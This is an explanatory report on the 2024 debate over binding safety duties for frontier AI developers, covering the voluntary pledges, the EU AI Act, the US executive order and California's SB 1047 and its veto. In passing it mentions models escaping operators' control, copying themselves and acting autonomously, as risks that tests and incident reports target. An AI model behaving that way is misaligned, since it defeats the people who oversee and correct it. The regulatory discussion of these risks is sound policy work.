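# Mandatory Safety Obligations for Frontier AI Developers: The 2024 Debate and Its Outcome

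## Voluntary pledges and proposed laws in 2024

In 2024 governments, AI companies and campaign groups argued over how to govern the most capable AI models. The fear was that such a model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks on a large scale, or might escape its operators' control. Some wanted a law requiring developers to guard against these outcomes, with penalties for those who did not. Others thought developers' public promises were enough, at least for now. By mid-year there were three sets of promises, and most of the leading Western developers had signed all three. There was less binding law. The European Union had just adopted a statute, the United States had a reporting rule based on a presidential order, and the United Kingdom had said it intended to legislate.

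### Frontier models, FLOP and open weights

The dispute concerns general-purpose models, which can write software, translate and answer questions about chemistry without a separate system for each task. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. In July 2023 the frontier models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2, but newer models have long since surpassed all three. A law that listed models by name would be out of date within a year or so, so lawmakers settled on a measurable criterion, the amount of computation used in training.

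Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine its output, until the model predicts its training data well. Each adjustment takes arithmetic. The unit of account is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication, for instance, of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. For an ordinary language model a rule of thumb gives the total:

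training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

A token is a word or a piece of a word in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the EU threshold of 10^25 and roughly a third of the American threshold of 10^26. The figure is the total number of operations over the whole of training, not a computer's speed in operations per second. What counts toward the total is partly a legal choice. Under a recital to the EU's AI Act, which appears in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

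*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training computation as "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", because it is a rough guide to capability, which is itself a rough guide to risk. However, a company can measure computation and can usually forecast it before training ends. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), therefore treat a threshold as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. They also discuss researcher Sara Hooker's objection that such thresholds may soon be obsolete. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. A rule meant for a handful of companies could come to cover many more unless the threshold is raised repeatedly.

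Many frontier developers keep a model's parameters, also known as its weights, on their own servers and sell access. By contrast, anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* states that open release can bring large benefits, including for safety research, but also makes safeguards easier to get around or remove. A developer can fix or withdraw a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies from other people's machines, so any duty to control a model after release is much harder to meet with open weights.

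### The White House, Bletchley and Seoul pledges

Seven companies made the first pledges in July 2023, when President Biden's administration brought them to the White House. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a copy of the announcement in an online archive of AI policy documents, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September.

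The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The most important here is red-teaming, in which people inside and outside a company attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The companies agreed to test whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to obtain, how well it finds and exploits software flaws, and whether it can copy itself. They also promised to protect unreleased weights from theft, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and publish a report on the capabilities and limits of each significant new release, including the safety tests they had run. The other commitments cover sharing information, marking AI-generated sound and images, research on bias and privacy, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

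Where a voluntary commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that released a model only as good as GPT-4 had not committed to reporting on it. Some of the wording was also noncommittal, such as the promise to "work toward" information sharing. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account.

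The companies meant their voluntary commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Companies that later opposed a particular bill had already agreed to wording that assumed some regulation would follow.

Sources differ on what AI companies promised at the international AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that four major developers agreed there to open their systems to testing before deployment. The official record, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), contains no such undertaking. Ten governments, the EU and a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft "recognised the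 importance" of working together on tests of the next generation of models. They agreed that testing should take place both before and after deployment. No company undertook to hand over a named model, or to do so by a given date.

In its press release, the UK government described a move away from leaving safety judgments solely to the companies, since governments would now have a role in ensuring that external testing happened. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to do such testing and told it to be ready for the models due in 2024. But if the developers made a firmer promise of access, it was not in the published statement, which makes it harder to tell whether any of them later broke it.

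The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 are much more specific. The British and South Korean governments announced 16 initial signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

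Every signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a written plan for dealing with severe risks, before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves the detail. A company was to:

- set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how it chose them;
- describe how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
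- lay down what it would do if a model reached one.

In the extreme case the signatories committed themselves "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That is a strong promise, but the text provided for no inspector or penalty and left each company to judge its own compliance. The company chose its thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and assessed whether a model had crossed them. It could change its approach later if it publicly explained why. It could withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The signatories also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders took part in assessing their risks, so a company could meet this commitment by saying that none did.

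### The binding measures

Among the binding measures, the EU's AI Act went furthest. It applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must meet stricter requirements. The European Commission explains this as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact.

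The law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission estimates that a training run of this size costs tens of millions of euros, which kept the number of companies affected small at first.

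A provider of a systemic-risk model has four further duties:

- to evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models;
- to keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

The EU AI Act exempts open-weight developers from some of the standard documentation requirements, but only if their model carries no systemic risk. The Act leaves the practical detail to a code of practice, which companies can follow to demonstrate compliance.

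To enforce these duties, the AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need its approval before releasing a model. The model duties applied only from 2 August 2025, so no developer yet had to comply with them while Californians were debating their own bill in 2024. The European Commission set August 2026 as the date from which it would enforce the duties with fines.

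The American measure was already in operation and required much less. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and what red-teaming had found.

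Until the Commerce Department set a technical definition, the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

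The reporting rule required companies only to share information. Before official testing guidance existed, a company had to report the results of any relevant red-teaming it had done, but the rule did not require it to do any. The rule also set no safety standard for models, and a later president could cancel it without Congress. President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

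Britain had put the least in writing. The Labour party won the election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said in February that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share information about their testing, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), which set out the new programme on 17 July, was vaguer. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The speech named bills for many of its other promises but not for this one, although observers had widely expected an AI bill, as Euronews (2024) noted.

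California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have made the developers of the largest models legally responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

### What "mandatory" can mean

People who called for mandatory safety rules in 2024 wanted different rules, and some companies accepted one kind of duty but fought another. The possible duties form a ladder, from the one that leaves a developer the most freedom to the one that leaves it the least. A law may combine several rungs or skip one. The AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate risk comes closest to the third rung, though its wording differs and regulators enforce it. Executive Order 14110 falls below the first rung because it required companies to give the government information but not to publish a plan.

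1. Publish a plan: the developer must write a safety framework and make it public, but it decides what goes in.
2. Keep to the plan: the developer faces a penalty or court order if it departs from its own framework, whether that framework is strict or lax.
3. Take reasonable care: the developer must take the precautions a sensible company would take in its position, even where its own plan asks for less.
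4. Submit to audit: an outside body checks whether the developer is meeting its obligations.
5. Obtain approval before release: the developer may not put a model on the market until a public authority agrees, as with a new medicine.

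## What California's SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 would have required a developer to publish and follow a safety plan, take reasonable care, and undergo an outside audit, but not to get the state's approval before releasing a model. Both houses passed the enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and sent it to the governor. Earlier drafts differed on important points, so a description from the spring or early summer of 2024 can be wrong about the final bill.

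### Which models the bill covered

A model would have counted as a "covered model" only if its training took more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in President Biden's executive order, and that much computing cost more than $100 million. The developer would have estimated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training, regardless of what it actually paid. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, described these models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

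A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, at a computing cost of $150 million at market prices, would have been covered because it exceeds both the 10^26 FLOP compute threshold and the $100 million cost threshold. At the same price per operation, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would have cost $90 million and would not have been covered, despite exceeding the compute threshold. As computing gets cheaper, more models exceed a fixed compute threshold, but $100 million also buys more operations. The cost test would therefore have slowed the growth in the number of covered models.

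AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a plain-text copy of the bill, requires California's Government Operations Agency to update the compute figures by January 2027 and every year after that. The agency would have had to consider federal thresholds, the views of industry, academics and open-source developers, and the computation used for models that had proved likely to cause serious harm. It could not have changed the $100 million figure, which would have risen only with inflation.

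Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data, could also create a covered model. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would itself have become a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the computing cost more than $10 million. At the prices in the example, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs $22.5 million, so a customer that spent $12 million adapting the firm's model would have had none of a developer's duties.

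The original developer's duties extended to "covered model derivatives", such as unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The term also covered copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of more than $10 million, so on a literal reading it excluded a copy fine-tuned for $50,000. The cost condition may be a drafting error, since the version before the Assembly committee in June did not have it in that provision. Either way, the developer's testing had to address the risks of later modification, including fine-tuning.

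### What counted as critical harm

Almost every duty in the bill referred to "critical harm", which the California Legislature defined as any of the following, where a covered model or a derivative caused or "materially enabled" it:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them;
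- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

A hiring system that discriminated, or a chatbot that spread false rumours about a candidate, would not have come near this definition.

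The bill also excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere in public. The second was harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to that software's ability to do harm. The third was harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had neither caused nor materially enabled.

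The words "ordinary person" matter in the first exclusion. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gives the example of a model that combines obscure virology papers into a method for making a bioweapon. Each paper may be public, but an ordinary person could not do the expert work of combining them, so the harm would still count. Nathan Calvin, who wrote the overview, was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and he presents the bill as its supporters understood it.

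### Before training

The firm in the example would have had to do much of the work before it began to train the model:

- protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by highly skilled and well-funded attackers;
- build the capability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly;
- write a safety and security protocol and put it into effect, with named senior staff responsible for compliance;
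- publish the protocol and send a copy to the Attorney General, the state's chief law officer;
- take reasonable care to implement any other appropriate measures against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model and all derivatives, but only those "controlled by a developer". If the developer had released the model's weights, the requirement would not have covered copies on other people's machines. The developer would also have had to consider whether switching off a model might disrupt critical infrastructure, for instance if a power company depended on it.

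The protocol was the bill's version of the safety framework that companies had promised at Seoul. It would have had to describe protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the duty of reasonable care. It would also have had to explain how the firm would test the model, when it would shut the model down, and how it could change the protocol. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the firm had followed them. The firm would still have written its own protocol, but a court could have found it inadequate.

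The firm could redact the published version to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, but the Attorney General could ask for the full text. The firm had to review the protocol every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

### Release, audits and incident reports

The next set of duties applied before the firm used the model for any purpose other than training it, reasonably evaluating it or complying with the law. This included internal uses, such as having the model write company software, as well as public release. The firm had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and, as far as reasonably possible, to make sure people could trace the model's actions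 back to it.

The bill would also have prohibited the firm from using or releasing the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It did not specify how probable a harm had to be for the risk to count as unreasonable. The firm would have made that judgment first, and would not have needed government approval before release. A court would have considered the question only if the Attorney General sued.

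The bill would have required the firm to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days of the model's first use and every year after that, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement would have had to assess the critical harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would be insufficient, and describe how the signing officer had verified compliance.

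From 1 January 2026, the firm would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to examine its compliance and internal controls. The auditor would have listed any breaches in a signed report, which the firm would have had to publish with the same permitted redactions. The state's binding rules for auditors were not due until January 2027, so the first audits would have relied on whatever best practices existed in a very new profession.

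SB 1047 would have required developers to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that made one reasonably likely. Reportable incidents included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting autonomously without a user's request. An incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so ordinary malfunctions would not have qualified.

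The bill's whistleblower rules would have covered contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers as well as ordinary employees. A developer could not have stopped them from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punished them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the bill's rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The second ground would have applied even if the model was too small for the bill to cover and the developer had broken no law. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who raised a concern.

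If the firm rented computing power from a large cluster, the cluster's operator would have had to record the firm's identity and means of payment, assess whether the firm intended to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the machines the firm was using.

### What a violation could cost

Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill's main enforcement section. The largest civil penalty depended on the market cost of the computing used in training. Pillsbury (2024), a law firm, gives the same percentages as the enrolled text: up to 10% of that cost for a first violation and up to 30% for any later one. For the firm in the example:

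first violation: 10% × $150 million = $15 million

each later violation: 30% × $150 million = $45 million

Two violations could therefore cost $60 million and three could cost $105 million. The bill set no overall cap on developers' penalties, although it limited fines on auditors and cluster operators to $10 million for related violations.

These penalties would have been available only from 2026, and only for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, theft or damage to property, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. If the firm had merely published its protocol late, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order publication but could not have claimed the $15 million. After a disaster, the percentage penalty would have been a small part of what the firm could have owed. A $15 million penalty is 3% of the $500 million in damage used in the bill's definition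 of critical harm. The Attorney General could also have sought monetary damages, punitive damages and legal costs, and the bill set no amount for any of them.

Much would have depended on whether the firm had taken reasonable care. The California Legislature listed four considerations as "relevant but not conclusive": the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the firm had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the firm had investigated and managed the risks. A firm that did less than its rivals would have been in a weak position, but if the whole industry was lax, each firm could have defended itself by citing the others' practices.

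The bill would have voided any contract term that shifted a developer's liability to customers in return for access to the model. A court could also have held related companies jointly responsible if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability unreasonably and that structure would have frustrated recovery.

### How amendments changed the bill

Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the text changed many times. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the version of 20 March. That version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, regardless of training cost, and any other model that could be expected to perform about as well. A developer could avoid most of the duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of the model having a hazardous capability.

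The 5 June draft, preserved in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), already contained the $100 million test and had replaced the demand to exclude the possibility of danger with "reasonable assurance". LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists four later amendments, on 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The bill changed between June and its final passage as follows.

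| Provision | Draft of 5 June | Enrolled bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Developer's declaration | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no perjury provision |
| State body | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency, overseen by a new nine-member board |
| Exemption for models without hazardous capabilities | Yes | No |
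| When a fine-tuned model counts as a new one | Over 25% of the original model's training computation | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and over $10 million |
| Civil penalty of up to 10%, then 30%, of computing cost | For any violation from 2026 | Only for harm or imminent risk, from 2026 |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 |
| Safety protocol | Copy to the Frontier Model Division | Published with redactions, with full access for the Attorney General |

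The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care drew the most attention. Under the June draft, a protocol had to provide reasonable assurance either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The draft said this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty", but the standard still focused on how the model would turn out, whereas reasonable care concerns how the developer behaves. A firm that tested thoroughly and missed a danger that nobody in its position could have foreseen would have had a better defence under the final wording.

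Calvin describes reasonable care as the most common standard in existing tort law, the law under which people sue for injuries. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that California already made people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care". SB 1047 would have applied this familiar standard to a new kind of risk. It would also have let the state go to court before anyone was hurt, with the developer's own protocol and audit reports as evidence.

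Under the perjury provision, an executive who signed a false certificate might have committed a crime. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that, after the August amendments, the bill carried only civil penalties for false statements to the authorities. The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division because, according to Calvin, stakeholders worried about excessive institutional overhead. The amended bill gave the division's most important tasks to the Government Operations Agency, which would update the compute threshold, issue safety guidance and write the rules for auditors.

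*All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) records that some supporters complained the final bill was a watered-down compromise. The description fits the penalties, because the June draft would have let the Attorney General seek $15 million from the firm in the example for a breach that hurt nobody. It fits other changes less well, because the final bill removed the exemption for models that a developer believed to be safe, and it made the protocols public.

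The version of SB 1047 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in June would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain an accredited auditor's certificate before using or releasing a model. The enrolled bill would have started audits two years earlier but dropped the certificate, so a private auditor could have criticised a developer publicly but could no longer have blocked a model's use or release.

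### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Early reports from Senator Scott Wiener's office give slightly different tallies of 49 to 15 in the Assembly (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and 29 to 9 in the final Senate vote (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) shows 48 Assembly members in favour in its roll call. Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine between May and August, even though several of the amendments addressed industry objections.

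Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected first that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. The bill's text supports his description of its scope. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but a model that cost $20 million to train would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was. Experts disagreed on whether size was nevertheless a sensible first filter.

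His second objection was that the bill ignored how people use a model. He said it did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill did base its duties on the model rather than its use, so the firm in the example would have had them even if it sold only a writing assistant. But the duties concerned only critical harms, and the bill did not require a separate safety assessment for each everyday task.

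Newsom also wanted rules that could adapt to a technology "still in its infancy" and that were based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was preparing guidance on national security risks, and to his own administration's study of threats to critical infrastructure. The bill allowed for annual updates to the compute thresholds and official safety guidance, but the legislature had fixed the basic approach. He was also concerned that the bill could harm innovation in California, which he described as home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

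If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a law that met the governor's first objection would have to cover more developers than SB 1047 did. That would be hard to reconcile with his wish not to hold back innovation, and he did not explain in his message how a future bill should resolve this conflict.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that there must be clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He rejected the views that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

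The legislature could have overridden Governor Newsom's veto with a two-thirds majority in each house. The Senate's 30 votes for the bill would have been enough, but the Assembly's 48 were six short of the 54 required. The deadline passed on 30 November without an override.

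## The case for binding obligations

Supporters of SB 1047 set out their reasons mostly in letters. Senator Wiener wrote to AI developers in May 2024, to the investment firms Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz in July, and to Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, who opposed the bill, in August. Four professors wrote to California's leaders on 7 August: Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning; the computer scientist Stuart Russell; and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Current and former employees of AI companies also wrote letters. Six arguments recur in these letters, and most of them support some kind of binding law even if one rejects this particular bill.

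### Who pays for a catastrophe

A company that releases a dangerous model keeps the revenue, but most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. If the company weighs only its own gains and losses, it will spend less on prevention than the total harm would justify.

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and lowers the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one percentage point. Suppose also that the developer can lose only $1 billion before it goes bankrupt.

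value of the safeguard to everyone: 1% × $10 billion = $100 million

value of the safeguard to the developer: 1% × $1 billion = $10 million

The safeguard is worth five times what it costs, but a developer that looked only at its own accounts would not pay for it.

In *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024) wrote that somebody always bears the cost of harm, and that the law should place it on whoever can best prevent it. They regarded liability as the way a free market makes companies take responsibility. They also claimed that liability could stop a release only if the developer itself thought the risk of catastrophe was too high. This claim is too strong, because a company might hold back a safe model for fear of a mistaken verdict or a long lawsuit.

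Developers also have their own reasons to be careful. Wiener (2024), in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, recalled that the self-driving car company Cruise lost so much trust after one collision that it had to cease operations. He was warning that one disaster could damage trust in all AI products, harming careful firms as well as the careless one. But the example also shows that an accident can ruin the company responsible, which gives companies a strong motive to prevent accidents of ordinary size. The externality argument is strongest for the largest disasters, where the damage far exceeds what the company can lose.

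The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic tried to counter the pressure to maximise profit by giving their boards unusually wide discretion. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) did not think such structures were enough, because AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". All 13 signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

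Another objection is that a terrorist who misuses a model is to blame for the attack, so the law should regulate how people use AI. Russell and colleagues agreed that the attacker should answer for the attack but saw no reason to excuse the developer entirely. The threat of punishment does little to stop someone who has no regard for the law, so the developer may be the only party that could both prevent the attack and be relied on to obey a court.

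### The cost of keeping a promise alone

Even a developer that wants to be careful may lose business to rivals that are not. Suppose that two firms compete for a market worth $200 million. Each has made a safety pledge, which it can keep or break. Keeping the pledge costs a firm $20 million and delays its product. If both firms keep their pledges, or both break them, they split the market equally. If only one breaks its pledge, it releases first and wins $160 million, leaving $40 million for the other. Every broken pledge also costs each firm $30 million in expected losses, because an accident would damage trust in the whole industry. The firms' profits, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

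| | Firm B keeps its pledge | Firm B breaks its pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Firm A keeps its pledge** | A: 80, B: 80 | A: −10, B: 130 |
| **Firm A breaks its pledge** | A: 130, B: −10 | A: 40, B: 40 |

If B keeps its pledge, A earns $130 million by breaking its own and $80 million by keeping it. If B breaks its pledge, A earns $40 million by breaking its own and loses $10 million by keeping it. A therefore does better by breaking its pledge whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Each ends up with $40 million when it could have had $80 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

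A law can change this outcome by making it unprofitable to break a pledge. In this example a firm always gains $50 million by breaking its pledge, so an expected penalty above $50 million would lead both firms to keep theirs. Both would then earn more than they did without the law. The expected penalty is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a $100 million fine with a one-in-four chance of payment would not be enough, because the expected penalty would be $25 million. Given SB 1047's limits on fines, most of the deterrence would have had to come from damages, court orders and critical audits.

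Supporters made the same argument without the numbers. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that Wiener's office helped to arrange, Bengio (2024) wrote that legal commitments would "level the competitive playing field". Wiener (2024) warned in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that voluntary commitments "may shift and change as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures".

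The argument depends on how much a firm gains by being first. If customers preferred safer products enough that the only firm to break its pledge would win less than $110 million of the market, each firm would do better by keeping its pledge, even without a law. A hospital may well pay more for a carefully tested model, but it has less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger build a weapon, because that harm would mostly fall on other people. Customers' caution is therefore a poor substitute for law on the risks that SB 1047 addressed.

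A common rule also binds only those it covers. SB 1047 would have applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not have escaped it by moving its headquarters to Texas. It would not have covered a foreign company with no business in the state, or a foreign government's programme. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; final version published in *Science*, May 2024) lists militaries and governments alongside companies among those that may cut corners to get ahead.

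A duty to take precautions also does not end the race to build more powerful models. In 2026, Wiener and the lawmakers behind similar laws in New York and Illinois were still asking the leading companies to agree on an independently verified pace of development until safety research caught up (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*).

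### Turning promises into duties

The leading developers had already promised at the White House and in Seoul to test their models for severe risks. If SB 1047 required little more than this, a company that kept its promises would have little extra to do, and the bill's main effect would be to make the promises enforceable. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, told Lofgren that this was the core of the bill. Tech Monitor reported that Bengio had welcomed the Seoul pledges but said that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

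Saunders and Kokotajlo both resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop its systems safely. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they argued that the company's opposition to requirements it claimed to meet voluntarily raised doubts about the strength of its commitments.

The pledges and the bill both covered testing, written safety plans and the protection of model weights. But no company had promised yearly audits or incident reports to the state, and the bill would have let a court find a company's plan inadequate. The third argument is therefore sound for testing and publication but understates what else the bill would have added.

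Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, responded to opponents who dismissed the risks as science fiction. They argued that if the opponents were right, companies should not mind being accountable for those risks, and if the opponents were wrong, it would be irresponsible to be unprepared. The first part of this argument leaves out the cost of compliance, since the developer of a harmless model would still have had to pay for tests, records and an auditor. Companies that expect legislators to turn their pledges into law may also pledge less next time.

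### What employees could report

Binding obligations do little if nobody outside the company can find out when it breaks them. Hilton and colleagues pointed out in June 2024 that AI companies knew a great deal about the limits of their systems and safeguards, but had only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell civil society. Employees could have disclosed this information, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help much either, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried the group were not yet regulated.

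They asked companies to accept four principles:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or to punish such criticism by withholding money that employees had earned;
- to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- to support open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

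The letter's signatories appealed to companies. They did not call for a statute or mention SB 1047, so the letter is evidence for the bill's premises, not an endorsement of it. However, the bill's whistleblower rules would have closed the legal gap the signatories described.

On 9 September, while the bill awaited Governor Newsom's decision, a much larger group of current and former AI company employees supported it outright. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatories, 37 of whom worked for companies that opposed the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) put the total at around 120. The signatories included Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah; Jan Leike, who had helped to lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI; and the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI.

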